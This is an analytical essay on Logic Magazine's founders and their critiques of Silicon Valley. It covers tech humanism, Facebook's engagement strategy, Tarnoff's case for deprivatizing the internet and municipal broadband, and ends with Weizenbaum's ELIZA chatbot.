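# The founders of Logic Magazine on Silicon Valley and AI

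## The writers and their case against humane technology

Jim Fingal, Christa Hartsock, Ben Tarnoff, Xiaowei Wang and Moira Weigel founded Logic, a small American magazine about technology, in San Francisco. All five signed the editorial in the first issue, which came out in early 2017. Incite at Columbia University, in *Logic(s) Magazine*, dates the founding to 2016, and The Stanford Daily, in *Be shameless* (2021), to 2017. The dates probably differ because the magazine took shape during the 2016 election campaign but wasn't printed until the next year. The editors paid for it from their own savings and printed 500 copies of the first issue, according to Harvard Magazine's *Logic Is a Little Magazine That Asks Big Questions* (2017). More than 60 percent of what they spent on that issue went to writers. They thought most writing about the industry was shallow because overworked reporters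 repeated anecdotes from publicists. At the end of 2022 the founders handed the magazine to a new editor in chief, J. Khadijah Abdurahman, and Wang stayed on as creative director (Abdurahman and Wang, 2022). It reappeared in 2023 as Logic(s), with Incite's support.

Outside the magazine, Fingal worked for a music software company and Hartsock held a fellowship at the nonprofit Code for America. Tarnoff had written two books of American history before he took a job in tech around 2015. In 2022 he published "Internet for the People", a history of the internet's privatization. Weigel, a scholar of literature and media, wrote "Labor of Love", about the invention of dating, and a 2017 essay on organizing tech workers. Tarnoff and Weigel also wrote "Voices from the Valley" together, in which tech workers describe their jobs.

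Logic's early years coincided with the techlash, the public backlash against large technology companies that grew after the 2016 US election. *The Tech Backlash We Really Need* (Sacasas, 2018) recounts the events. Critics first blamed Facebook for spreading false stories, and then learned that Russian agents had used its advertising tools to stoke tensions among American voters. Two groups of investors pressed Apple over the iPhone's addictiveness. In March 2018, news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had harvested the data of more than 87 million Facebook users under false pretences. Facebook lost $75 billion of market value within a week but soon regained nearly all of it. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified before Congress in April. *How Data Privacy Blunders and Conspiracy Theories Helped Fuel the 'Techlash'* (Vanian, 2018) also lists smartphone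 addiction as a cause, and this was the grievance that people inside the industry were most willing to discuss.

### The argument of the 2018 essay

Tarnoff and Weigel (2018) criticize those insiders, whom they call "tech humanists", in *Why Silicon Valley Can't Fix Itself*, which the Guardian published that May. By their definition, tech humanists believe that digital products harm our health and our humanity and that better design is the cure. The group's best-known spokesman was Tristan Harris, a former "design ethicist" at Google who ran the Center for Humane Technology, a San Francisco nonprofit founded in 2018. Harris argued, roughly, that companies earn money from attention, so they build products that are as addictive as possible. In his view, these products exploit weaknesses in the human mind, and designers who understand those weaknesses can build products that don't exploit them.

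Tarnoff and Weigel accept much of this. They agree that the addictiveness is deliberate, and they credit the tech humanists for saying so. But they argue that the critique should go further, because design decisions are symptoms of the fact that a few billionaires own the digital infrastructure everyone else depends on.

Tarnoff and Weigel begin their case in the early 1960s, when computers were mainframes that only governments, universities and corporations could afford. The US Department of Defense, the industry's biggest customer, was cutting its purchases, and opponents of the Vietnam war saw the machines as instruments of the war. Engineers and hobbyists in northern California solved both problems by making computers small, interactive and friendly. In 1972 Stewart Brand, the counterculture entrepreneur behind the Whole Earth Catalog, called for computing that served human interests.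 Steve Jobs, who read the Catalog, sold that idea to the world, first with the Macintosh and later with the iPhone. People would carry a "humanized" computer everywhere and look at it all day. Tarnoff and Weigel therefore argue that making technology more human, as Harris proposes, is how the problems began.

This account is persuasive as history, and it explains why executives picked up the new vocabulary so easily. It is weaker as an objection to Harris, because he wants machines that are easy to put down, while Brand and Jobs wanted machines that were easy to use. Both aims are called "human", but we can infer little about the results of pursuing his from the results of pursuing theirs.

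Tarnoff and Weigel write that people and their tools have always changed together. Stone tools may have shaped the evolution of the hand. Socrates worried that writing would ruin memory, and people have lost some abilities and gained others with each new medium since. If human nature keeps changing, we cannot use it as a fixed standard for judging a smartphone. Treating it as fixed also gives a person a kind of authority, because whoever knows what humans really are can tell the rest of us how to live. Harris has said as much: "We have a moral responsibility to steer people's thoughts ethically."

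They offer the "cyborg" as an alternative to tech humanism, taking the term from Donna Haraway, a biologist and philosopher of science, who uses it for a hybrid of animal and machine. They argue that if humans are thoroughly technological creatures, the power to shape technology should be a basic human right that everyone exercises together. They therefore want governments to tax the large firms, shrink them with antitrust law and restrict what they do with personal data. They also want the public to build services that it owns itself or that users and workers own cooperatively, a programme Tarnoff worked out at length in his 2022 book.

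### Does the argument need the cyborg?

The sharpest reply came from Sacasas, who shared half of the diagnosis. He had already written that the Center offered "a recalibration of the system", and he agreed that companies would absorb its ideas and come out stronger. But in *Cyborg Discourse is Useless* he rejected the philosophy. Any effect that stone tools had on the human hand took many millennia, and the article that Tarnoff and Weigel cite for this effect is cautious about it. A nature that changes so slowly can still serve as a standard for judging an app. The cyborg view is also a theory of human nature, since it holds that our species is essentially technological. And even if we have always been cyborgs, that doesn't help anyone make an actual decision, such as whether a school should allow phones. Sacasas adds that the tech industry can absorb cyborg talk as easily as humanist talk,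 and that the transhumanists, who hope to transcend the human body through technology, already have.

A writer at Patheos, a website on religion, defended a modest use of the idea, arguing that the long history of humans and tools has lessons for living with new ones. That may be so, but as Sacasas argued, we can know how people adapted to past tools without knowing which adaptations were good.

Sacasas therefore has the stronger argument about human nature. Tarnoff himself later wrote about the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, whose humanism depends on a firm line between people and machines. But the political argument doesn't depend on the idea of the cyborg. Tarnoff and Weigel mention an autistic boy who stares at a screen because it lets him bear the company of other people. That example supports their argument better than the stone tools do. Even if human nature never changed, a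 designer in San Francisco could still be wrong about what is good for this boy, who has no say in what the designer decides.

They push the point too far when they turn to medicine. Tech humanists like to speak of public health, and Harris has compared Snapchat to cigarettes. Tarnoff and Weigel object that this shuts out democratic debate, because nobody votes on how to treat a disease. That is true of a patient's prescription, but legislatures regularly vote on tobacco taxes, smoking bans and warning labels, after long public arguments in which doctors are one party among several. If social media were like cigarettes, it would therefore call for more political debate.

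Sacasas raises a harder problem for the democratic remedy, which is that "society as a whole" may not want what Tarnoff and Weigel want. Most people may be content to trade their data for convenience. Some evidence comes from Europe, where regulators make Meta, Facebook's parent company, offer ad-free versions of its apps for about €6 to €8 a month. Fewer than one user in ten thousand has taken the offer. A person who declines to pay €8 may still vote for stricter rules, since voting is free and the rules would bind the company for everyone. Still, nobody should assume that most people want such rules.

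### Facebook and "time well spent"

Most of the essay's evidence comes from Facebook. In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that the company would prioritize "time well spent", the name of Harris's earlier advocacy group, over total time spent. A couple of weeks later Facebook reported that time on the site had fallen by about 5 percent, or 50 million hours a day. Spread over the 2.2 billion users that Tarnoff and Weigel count, the cut comes to less than a minute and a half a day each.

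They read the change as a business decision. Facebook kept a measure called "coefficient", which estimated how close any two users were. It recorded likes, profile visits and messages, and gave messages the most weight. The company used the measure to choose which posts a person saw and in what order. It was useful for advertising too, because close friends tend to like the same things, so an advertiser could aim at the friends of people who already liked a product. An evening of viral videos adds little to such a measure, while an evening of messages to friends adds a lot. By steering people from videos towards friends, Facebook could collect better data in less time and look considerate while doing it. Tarnoff and Weigel compare this with English factory owners in the 19th century, who could not lengthen the working day any further and so used machinery to get more out of each hour. (Marx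 tells the same story in "Capital".)

They write that the change seemed to be working, and cite first-quarter "earnings" of $11.97 billion. That figure was revenue, which is what the company took in before costs. We also can't tell from one good quarter, so soon after the change, whether the change contributed to it.

They also ask readers to calculate what their time on Facebook is worth, given the company's market value of $500 billion and its 2.2 billion users. That works out to about $227 per user, which is what each would receive, once, if someone bought the whole company at that price and divided the money among them. This figure doesn't measure the value of a user's time, because market value is investors' guess at all future profits, including those from Instagram and WhatsApp, and it reflects the work of engineers and the cost of data centers as well as users' attention. The $227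 is also an average over people whom advertisers value very differently.

Revenue is more relevant to the question. Dividing the quarter's $11.97 billion by the same number of users gives about $5.40 each. Dividing it by the hours they spent, roughly 950 million a day for 90 days, gives 14 cents an hour, which is too high for Facebook alone because the revenue includes Instagram's. These figures support the claim that users' time is collectively worth a great deal to the company, but they give much less support to the idea that a payment for data would change any one person's life.

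Tarnoff and Weigel predicted that Facebook would come to rely on exchanges between friends. The best evidence on what happened comes from *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), an antitrust case that Meta won in November 2025. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Americans spend only 17 percent of their time on Facebook looking at content from friends, and 7 percent on Instagram. Most of the rest goes to short videos by strangers, which an algorithm picks. Between early 2023 and early 2025, the share of time spent on friends' content fell by almost a quarter on Facebook and by more than a third on Instagram.

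The company had gone in the opposite direction. The court gave several reasons. Nearly everyone now owns a smartphone and keeps up with friends in group chats. Mobile data became fast and cheap enough for video, recommendation algorithms improved, and people's lists of Facebook friends became outdated. TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018 with an endless feed of strangers' videos, and Meta copied it with Reels. When Meta withheld Reels from a control group on Instagram, the users who had it spent almost 50 percent more time on the app. When it raised or lowered the amount of friends' content on Facebook by 20 percent, time on the site hardly changed. Tarnoff and Weigel had written that Facebook could not keep trying to increase total time and would have to get more value from less of it, but in 2025 the court described Meta's goal as getting people to spend as much time as possible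 on its apps.

One part of their account holds up a little better, because people who once posted to everyone now send things privately, often inside Meta's apps, and messages were the signal Facebook valued most in 2018. They also seem to have been right to suspect that "time well spent" would last only as long as it suited the business. After promising that people would spend less time on Facebook and see more from friends, the company responded to pressure from a rival by increasing both the time they spent and the amount they saw from strangers.

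The court also found that Meta holds no monopoly, whereas Tarnoff and Weigel call Facebook one in their essay and name antitrust law among their remedies. The judge required proof of a current monopoly and counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors, so the ruling does not settle whether Facebook was a monopoly in 2018. But this attempt to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp failed.

### Profit, ownership and cause

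Tarnoff and Weigel use the Facebook example to illustrate a general claim, that surveillance, fake news and bad conditions in Amazon's warehouses exist only because they are profitable. They conclude that the question is who owns the machines.

Profit can explain both why Facebook favoured posts from friends in 2018 and why it favoured posts from strangers by 2025. Reels earned Meta less money in the short term because it carried fewer advertisements, but one can argue that losing users to TikTok would have cost more. Each of these explanations may well be true. But since profit could have explained either outcome, no one could have used it to predict which to expect. The court's list of causes (cheap data, better algorithms and a new rival) is more useful for that.

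Profit also does not explain everything on Tarnoff and Weigel's own list. Facebook made money from the attention that false stories attracted, but the Russian agents who spread some of them had political aims. In *Why Silicon Valley is turning against the machines*, Norman Lewis, who writes on innovation, agrees that Harris dodges the question of the advertising business but argues that demand from users came first. According to Lewis, children who grew up under constant adult supervision wanted somewhere to meet out of sight, and social media gave it to them. Lewis offers no data for this, and it would not explain why the products took the form they did. Still, it is a fair reminder that a user-owned Facebook would have the same users.

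Even if profit is the whole cause, it does not follow that ownership must change. A fine, a tax or a lawsuit can make a practice unprofitable while the same shareholders keep the company. The European Union's data protection law, which Tarnoff and Weigel welcome, works this way. Showing that ownership itself matters would require comparing services that do the same job under different owners. The essay's one worked example of this kind is municipal broadband in Chattanooga, Tennessee, but a broadband network, unlike a social media platform, does not have to rank the posts it carries. Tarnoff and Weigel's argument is strongest on authority, because users currently have no vote on who decides what three billion people see.

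### The Center's answer

The humane technology camp instead tried to change what is profitable. Its approach was partly political from the start. Tarnoff and Weigel wrote that the Center's proposals "remain confined to the personal level", but Sacasas found that two of the four planks on its website that spring were political pressure and engaging tech employees. In These Times, a left-wing magazine that was just as critical of the Center, also reported that it planned to lobby Congress. However, the lobbying was for different design standards, so the charge that the Center ignored ownership stands.

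The charge of elitism lasted longer. In April 2019 Harris presented a new agenda against "downgrading humanity" to about 300 people at a San Francisco jazz hall. Axios observed in *Former Googler outlines how Big Tech can stop "downgrading humanity"* (2019) that the movement would need allies inside the big companies. Some critics objected that rich people in an expensive city were explaining manipulation and forgetting inequality. In *Critical Discussion of Tristan Harris' Event*, a thread on the Center's community forum, one member thought this criticism was partly right but harsh.

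Since then the Center has shifted its focus to AI and, to a large extent, to litigation. Its *Policy in Action* describes how it helped launch lawsuits against OpenAI, Character.AI and Google over psychological harm from chatbots. According to its *Litigation Case Study*, the Center briefed the plaintiffs' lawyers in the Character.AI case on how the product worked, and in May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the suit. The Center's AI program now covers laws and social norms as well as product design, and its *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future* gives the aim as shifting the incentives behind AI. In March 2026 the Center endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and a technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation.

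An organization that sues companies and signs declarations with unions is hard to call depoliticized, since it has moved beyond appealing to designers' goodwill. It still treats the harm as a fault in the product, as a product liability suit must, and it doesn't change who owns the companies. But if the suits succeed, harmful designs will become expensive, and Tarnoff and Weigel's own premise about profit implies that companies will then drop them.

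### Who was supposed to do it

Tarnoff and Weigel wrote that "everyone, together" should make the decisions, which leaves open who would force the companies to give them up. Weigel had proposed an answer in her 2017 essay, *Coders of the world, unite*. According to getAbstract's summary, she argued that consumers were unlikely to abandon the big platforms and regulators had failed to curb them, but the companies might find it harder to ignore their own workers. *Coders of the world, unite* described a "Tech Left" that wanted to transform the industry before it served worse ends. Weigel considered the Tech Workers Coalition, founded by an engineer and a cafeteria worker, the most radical group. Portside reported that the coalition began meeting in 2014, grew quickly after Donald Trump's election, and put most of its effort into union campaigns among low-wage workers.

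For a while, events went as Weigel had hoped. Google employees fought their company's Pentagon contract for Project Maven, a military AI project, and Tarnoff published an interview with one of the organizers in June 2018. A mass walkout at Google followed, and Tarnoff wrote in Logic that a tech worker movement was taking shape.

By 2023 Tarnoff had changed his mind. "I'm not convinced that anything like a 'tech worker movement' still exists," he said in an interview in *A Marx for All Seasons* (Tarnoff and Nelson, 2023). Management had fired some of the key organizers and others had burned out. Most importantly, much of the political energy of the Trump years had faded when Trump left the White House. Workers had formed a record number of tech unions in the United States in 2021, as MIT Technology Review reported in *Why the balance of power in tech is shifting toward workers* (2022), and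 Tarnoff did not dispute this growth. He counted around a dozen white-collar tech unions, the largest of them a unit of more than 600 people at the New York Times. But under American labor law, unions bargain over things like salary floors and remote work, and have great difficulty bargaining over what the company builds, which is what the Google organizers had wanted a say in.

He thought journalists should now watch the struggle in Nairobi, where more than 150 workers had voted that May to form a union. Some of them had helped create ChatGPT, and others kept Facebook and TikTok running.

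## How the internet was privatized and how Tarnoff would reverse it

Tarnoff's thesis in "Internet for the People" is that the internet "is broken because the internet is a business", a line quoted by reviewers such as The New Republic. He uses "privatization" to mean both the handover of the network to private firms and the slower spread of the profit motive through every layer of it. The book starts with the cables and machines that carry data, which Tarnoff calls the pipes, then moves up to websites and apps.

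### The pipes

The Pentagon paid for the early research because it wanted soldiers in the field to be able to use its large computers. In *Why Waste Our Data in Online Malls*, an interview with Laczó, Tarnoff gives the example of a small computer in a jeep in Vietnam that needed to exchange data with a mainframe in northern Virginia. To allow this, engineers wrote a protocol, a set of rules that lets different computer networks communicate, and in 1977 they tested it from a van full of computers. According to Chicago Review, Tarnoff thinks private companies could not have produced the protocol, because the research cost more than any firm could risk and commercial networks would have been incompatible with one another.

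In the 1980s the National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds basic research, built a national network that researchers without military ties could join. The government had always planned to pass the network on to companies, and when the web brought a rush of new users, the agency moved sooner than expected. In 1995 it gave up the network without asking for payment or setting conditions. Maia (2023) points out in a *Book Review* for the journal tripleC that the companies already owned much of the infrastructure, because the government had been leasing its lines from contractors. Telecom lobbyists said that full private control was the only way to bring the internet to the public. Tarnoff calls this a false choice, and his main evidence is a bill that failed.

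In June 1994, Senator Daniel Inouye of Hawaii introduced a bill to make telecom networks reserve capacity for free use by schools, libraries, public broadcasters, state and local governments and some other nonprofits, as Behrens (1994) reported in *Inouye bill would reserve capacity on infohighway*. The bill named 20 percent as an appropriate share but let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) require less. It would also have created a fund to help these users with their costs. The justification was that the companies ran their networks over public land and public airwaves. Around 100 groups backed the bill. Inouye invited the telecom industry to testify, but nobody from it attended, according to the hearing record, *S. 2195, the National Public Telecommunications Infrastructure Act of 1994* (U.S. Senate, 1994).

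In August the Commerce Committee put a much weaker version into a larger telecom bill. The maximum share fell to 5 percent, and users would have to pay the cost of adding the capacity. Current's *Senate trims 'public lane' on infopike* (1994) noted that the committee also exempted cable television, so the rule covered only kinds of broadband network that did not exist yet. By late September the larger bill's sponsor, Senator Ernest Hollings, had declared it dead. He and Vice President Al Gore blamed the Bell telephone companies, as Bradley (1994) wrote in *Washington Hotline*.

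Tarnoff says that telecom lobbying defeated Inouye's proposal. This is roughly right, though by then the Bell companies were fighting a bill that rearranged their whole industry, and the public share was a small part of it. Congress did have a choice, since a Senate committee approved a version of the idea. The bill's likely effect is less clear, because even with 20 percent reserved for public use, private companies would have owned the networks, and the FCC could have ended the reservation once the networks were open and had enough capacity. The New Republic also mentions a bolder option, in which the government would have kept its network and extended it to rural areas.

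### Online malls

After the internet's infrastructure was privatized, companies still had to work out how to make money from what people did online, and many that tried went under when the dot-com bubble burst in 2000 and 2001. Tarnoff explains the problem using Marx's distinction between capitalists taking over an activity largely as they find it and rebuilding it to suit their purposes. The internet of the late 1990s was privately owned, but much of it was still as researchers had designed it. In Tarnoff's account, eBay showed how to rebuild it, and Google, Amazon, Facebook and Uber went much further.

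These companies call themselves platforms. The word used to mean a set of technical components on which programmers build applications. Tarnoff, following the scholar Tarleton Gillespie, thinks companies stretched its meaning because it sounds open and neutral and so hides how much they control. He prefers "online mall", an idea he takes from the scholar Jathan Sadowski. An online mall is a privately owned space whose owner writes the rules, connects the people inside, records what they do, and benefits as more of them come. Unlike an ordinary mall, which collects rent from its shops, an online mall can collect "data rents" from teenagers who are only there to see their friends.

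Facebook needs data to sell targeted advertising, and it gets more data when people stay on the site and react. Its algorithms therefore favor provocative posts, and Tarnoff argues that the political right is especially good at producing them. He doesn't think the advertising works very well, but Facebook can make money as long as advertisers believe it does. He cites the writer Tim Hwang, who thinks advertisers pay far too much for online attention, and he rejects the idea that Mark Zuckerberg has built a mind-control machine.

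Online malls also manage workers. Companies have long used computer networks to move office work to cheaper places, and software now lets them supervise people they never meet. Uber, for example, rates its drivers and can remove them, and drivers and passengers both depend on it to find each other. Tarnoff writes about Doug Schifter, a New York livery driver who wrote columns about how Uber had flooded the city with cars and pushed down prices. Schifter could no longer make a living, and in February 2018 he killed himself.

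The mall metaphor describes that kind of power well, but it is less useful for explaining where the money comes from. In *Internet for the People*, a podcast interview named after the book, Tarnoff told Hendrix (2022) that data rents are "really where the money is". That is true of Google and Facebook, but Uber takes a cut of each fare, and Amazon's most important source of income, according to Maia, is its cloud business, which rents out computing power. The difference matters for policy because a strict law on personal data would hurt Facebook but would have done little for Schifter.

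### The remedy and the idea of democracy behind it

Tarnoff calls his remedy deprivatization, and it organizes the demands of the 2018 essay into two steps. Governments would first break up the largest firms, stop them from buying others, and force them to make their services interoperable, so that people on one service could communicate with people on another. Public policy would then support public and cooperative services until they replaced the malls. Tarnoff models this on the activist Angela Davis's writing on prison abolition, in which many institutions together replace the prison.

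Tarnoff's proposals would not take the internet back to the network of 1990. He explains this by comparison with the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed the machines that threatened their livelihoods. The historian E. P. Thompson wrote that they longed for a fairer, more communal past that had never really existed, and used it to imagine a future in which technology served human needs. Tarnoff would like people to feel a similar nostalgia for futures the internet could have had, such as Inouye's. When Hendrix asked whether sabotage might be necessary, Tarnoff did not quite answer. He said the Luddites were perceptive thinkers about technology who opposed particular machines because those machines would make their families starve, which is what happened. This is a good defense of their judgment, though it also shows that they failed to stop the machines.

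Tarnoff bases his case for public ownership on a two-part definition of democracy. Self-rule means having what you need to lead the life you choose, such as food, housing, health care and, now, an internet connection. Collective rule means taking part in the decisions that affect you. Tarnoff connects the two by arguing that everyone will get enough resources only if people have a say in how society distributes them.

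He supports the claim about self-rule with a 2018 finding by Microsoft researchers that more than 162 million Americans did not use the internet at broadband speeds. The New Republic wrongly describes this as nearly half the country lacking access to broadband. *Community-Owned Fiber Networks* (Talbot, Hessekiel and Kehl, 2018) cites an estimate that almost 30 million people had no access to wired home broadband. Most of the rest of the 162 million could presumably have bought it but had a slow plan, old equipment or no subscription. In a survey the paper cites, a third of people without a subscription gave cost as the main reason.

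Community networks, which belong to a public body or to their users, are meant to satisfy both parts of the definition. Tarnoff argues that they can charge less because they don't pay dividends or enormous executive salaries. Some are rural electric cooperatives that have moved into broadband and must hold regular board elections to keep their federal tax exemption. But Tarnoff told Harloe that municipalities own most community networks. People in those towns elect a mayor or council with many other responsibilities, so they have much less say over the network than a cooperative's members do.

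### The dispute with the anti-monopoly reformers

Tarnoff wants to use the tools of the New Brandeisians but disagrees with their diagnosis. This school is named after Louis Brandeis, the Supreme Court justice who distrusted big business, and its best-known member is Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. The New Brandeisians believe that a few firms dominate the internet's markets and that fair competition would improve things. Tarnoff told Laczó that "the problem is the market itself".

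Tarnoff gives the example of Facebook, which began designing for engagement when it was a small company trying to outgrow its rivals. Because competition led to that design, more of it is unlikely to fix the problem. He says a dozen Facebooks would do little about right-wing propaganda. Later events support him, since competition from TikTok led Meta to make its apps more absorbing.

The reformers have a good reply, however. If people could take their friends with them when they left a service, one with a calmer feed might attract users, and companies would have a reason to compete on something other than attention. The arrival of TikTok did not test this, because TikTok and Facebook sell the same thing to the same advertisers, and anyone who leaves either of them leaves their contacts behind. There is also a political argument for breaking up large firms, which is that a dozen Facebooks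 might each spread propaganda, but no single owner would write the rules for three billion people. Tarnoff should care about this, since he objects to the mall owner's hidden authority.

Tarnoff seems right that competition alone would not fix social media. But his Facebook example involves firms that make their money from advertising, so it does not show that every market has the same effect. A service that charges a flat monthly fee gains little from an extra hour of scrolling. The community networks Tarnoff favors also sell in a market. He told Laczó that they have to make money to survive, but differ in being able to put other goals ahead of profit.

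### What community networks charge and what they cost

Tarnoff says that community networks tend to offer much better service at much lower cost than companies like Comcast. He usually says there are more than 900 of these networks, but the estimate quoted in his book is for the number of communities served, and one network can serve several.

Talbot and colleagues found that community-owned networks usually charged less than their private competitors. In late 2015 and 2016 they collected advertised prices from 40 community-owned networks that run fiber-optic cable to people's homes. They compared each network's cheapest plan that met the federal definition of broadband with the cheapest such plan from a private competitor in the same place. The community network was cheaper over four years in 23 of the 27 communities they could compare. In the other 13, either no competitor offered a broadband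 plan or a competitor's website terms discouraged data collection. Private companies often advertised a low rate that jumped after 12 months, while almost all the community networks kept their prices steady.

A municipal network's prices may be low because it is efficient or because taxpayers are covering its losses. *Municipal Fiber in the United States* (Yoo, Lambert and Pfenninger, 2021) identified 88 municipal fiber projects operating in 2011 and studied the 15 that had published complete, separate accounts. It tracked each project's cash flow up to 2019, excluding transfers from other city funds. None of the 15 could have paid its bills every year without outside money or debt relief. Only two, in Chattanooga, Tennessee, and Wilson, North Carolina, were on track to repay their original debt on time. Three projects defaulted and three sold their operations at a loss; Burlington, Vermont,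 and Dunnellon, Florida, did both. On a more generous test, which assumes ideal decisions about construction and borrowing, seven were on track to break even.

The main problem seems to have been too few customers. Lafayette, Louisiana, expected 29,555 by 2016 but had 17,686. All 15 cities built in areas where at least one private company already offered broadband, so we can learn little from the results about places that private companies don't serve. The study also doesn't compare the cities with private firms that built fiber in similar towns. Tarnoff would add that the big providers have taken billions in federal subsidies and repeatedly failed to deliver in rural areas.

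Community Networks, a site that campaigns for municipal broadband, criticized an earlier version of the study for its "narrow financial perspective". A city may reasonably lose money on a network, as it does on a library, if residents get enough in return, but it should tell them beforehand that it expects a loss. These cities had told investors that the networks would pay for themselves.

Chattanooga is the best case for the benefits of public broadband. Guttentag (2018) reports in *A Light in Digital Darkness* that the city-owned electric utility spent about $330 million on a fiber network and a modern power grid, including $111 million from a federal grant. A study commissioned by the utility put the benefits to the local economy at $865 million and at least 2,800 jobs. Guttentag also cites an estimate that savings on the grid and fees from the internet business would have covered the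 costs even without the grant. Other cities can't easily copy this, because most of the savings depend on owning an electric utility. About 20 states also restricted public broadband when Guttentag wrote, and Tennessee law stops Chattanooga from selling below cost to poorer customers.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposes the whole project. ITIF's *Anticorporate Broadband Populists’ Real Agenda* (2022) quotes a 2019 article by Tarnoff as evidence that critics of American broadband really want to abolish private provision. It argues that they exaggerate the problems, since the median fixed connection in 2020 ran at 131 megabits per second, the sixth fastest in the world, and few households need the gigabit speeds that Chattanooga offers. It also argues that cities face the same high costs as companies when they build in remote areas.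 ITIF would instead subsidize private companies to build there and help poor households pay, much as the government provides food stamps but doesn't run grocery stores. ITIF (2021) adds that networks need constant investment, and that cities cannot match a company like AT&T, which spent $4 billion on equipment and construction in a single quarter.

Techdirt's *Yet Another Telecom-Backed Think Tank Insists U.S. Broadband Is Great, Actually* reports that large telecom companies fund ITIF, but ITIF's arguments still need an answer. The scale argument is weak, because a city's network only has to serve that city, and towns in Vermont have joined together to build networks. The comparison with food stamps is stronger. If subsidies can give everyone a good connection, they satisfy the self-rule part of Tarnoff's definition without changing who owns the networks. Tarnoff would then have to rely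 on the collective-rule part and show that people want a vote on how their broadband company works.

Newer evidence is mixed, and much of it comes from supporters or opponents of public networks. ITIF examined 20 randomly chosen public networks in *Government-Owned Broadband Networks Are Not Competing on a Level Playing Field* (2024) and concluded that most local governments lack the skill and scale to run one well, though a public network could be "the least bad option" where no company will build. The testing company Ookla compared 14 of the largest municipal providers with their local competitors, on speed alone, between December 2024 and December 2025. Eight of the 14 had faster uploads, according to TelecomLead's *U.S. Municipal Broadband Networks Deliver Faster Upload Speeds and Strong Fiber Performance*. That result is respectable, but Community Networks overstates it in *Municipal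 Broadband Leaves Big National ISPs in the Dust, Report Finds*.

Seven municipal networks opened in 2025, according to Community Networks' *Meet the Municipal Networks that Launched in 2025*. That year, the federal government cancelled one broadband program and restructured another. Meanwhile, the gap such networks were meant to fill has narrowed. James Madison Institute's *Public Networks, Private Costs* (2026), a brief against public networks, reports that about 95 percent of locations had at least one provider of adequate speed by December 2024, and that prices fell 63 percent after inflation between 2015 and 2025. But a town with a single expensive provider lacks competition and still has good reason to consider building its own network. The case is much harder to make in New York, where PPI, another think tank, finds that nearly every address already has several fast providers.

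### From cables to social media

Even completely successful reform of the cables would not address most of Tarnoff's complaints, which are about Facebook, Google and Uber. He admits that these services are harder to reform. He told Harloe that moving data through a cable is the same job whether Comcast or AT&T does it, while the services differ greatly and need "more imagination". His proposals include cooperatives such as Up & Go, a New York cleaning service whose workers own the app that finds them clients. For social media he suggests Mastodon, free software that lets people run small communities with their own rules and connect them to others. Public libraries could run the servers and help people set up accounts.

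Maia finds library-run social networks attractive and probably workable locally, but sees little room to scale them up. Network effects are a large part of the difficulty. A broadband customer in Chattanooga can reach the entire internet on the first day, even if no other city builds a network. Someone who joins a library's social network can reach only the people on that network and any others that connect to it. If Facebook had to connect to it too, the problem would mostly disappear, because members could reach Facebook's users the way people with different email providers can write to each other. So public social media, unlike public broadband, depends heavily on an interoperability rule, which Khan's school also wants.

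Interoperability doesn't solve the problem of moderation, because someone still has to decide which posts to remove. The New Republic says that hateful communities cannot spread their message as quickly on Mastodon, where each community sets its own rules. But a public library is part of the government, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to remove lawful speech, including much of the bigotry that Tarnoff objects to on Facebook. A cooperative would have more freedom to remove such posts, but it would need money for moderators, and few people seem willing to pay for social media, judging by how few Europeans have bought the ad-free versions of Meta's apps. That leaves tax funding, which a government may later decide to withdraw.

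Tarnoff knows from one of his own examples that a government can shut down public technology projects. In the 1980s the Greater London Council, then run by the left of the Labour Party, set up Technology Networks, where ordinary people could use machine tools and get expert help to design things they needed. Some participants later campaigned for warmer homes and formed energy cooperatives. Margaret Thatcher's government closed the centers. Maia objects that Tarnoff relies on the state to fix a problem the state helped cause. Tarnoff also warns that local control in America has often protected racism and kept the money of rich communities away from poor ones, and he wants regional and national bodies as well as local ones.

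All of this would take a mass movement, and Tarnoff thinks it should start with Comcast, because many people already dislike it and a working alternative exists. An organizer could knock on doors and ask people how they feel about their internet bill. When someone at an event for the book asked him where to sign up, he had to say he didn't know. He told Harloe that there were "not even the stirrings" of a movement to deprivatize the internet.

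## What computers should not be asked to do

In July 2023 Tarnoff published an essay in the Guardian about Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the first chatbot in the 1960s and later became a harsh critic of artificial intelligence. Journalists had started mentioning Weizenbaum again after ChatGPT came out the year before, but Tarnoff thought there was more to him than the chatbot. That August he discussed the argument with Paris Marx, host of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, in the episode *AI Criticism Has a Decades-Long History*. Tarnoff had previously asked who owns computers and what the owners use them for, but with Weizenbaum he took up the question of whether some jobs are wrong for a computer no matter who owns it.

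Weizenbaum grew up in Berlin in a Jewish family that left for Detroit in 1936. In the late 1940s he helped a professor build a computer. Around the same time, he went into psychoanalysis after a painful divorce. By 1963 he was at MIT, where the Pentagon was funding Project MAC, an effort to make computing interactive. Programmers had usually handed a stack of punch cards to an operator and come back the next morning to see whether their code had worked. Project MAC let many people share one machine through typewriters and get answers quickly.

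### ELIZA

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described a program that held a typed conversation in English. The program searched each sentence for keywords and chose the one with the highest rank. Each keyword had templates for splitting the sentence into parts, and each template had rules for reassembling the parts. If someone typed "I am very unhappy these days," the program could match "I am", keep the rest, and put a stock phrase in front to produce "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" The rule worked the same way whatever the remaining words meant. If the program found no keyword, it typed something like "please go on" or went back to an earlier remark.

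Weizenbaum kept the rules in a separate file called a script. The best-known script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who lets the client take the lead. He chose a therapist because a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes there is a reason for the question. The program worked about as well as he reported. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how researchers found early code in his archives and got it running. With the published script, the code reproduced the conversation in his paper in all but two places.

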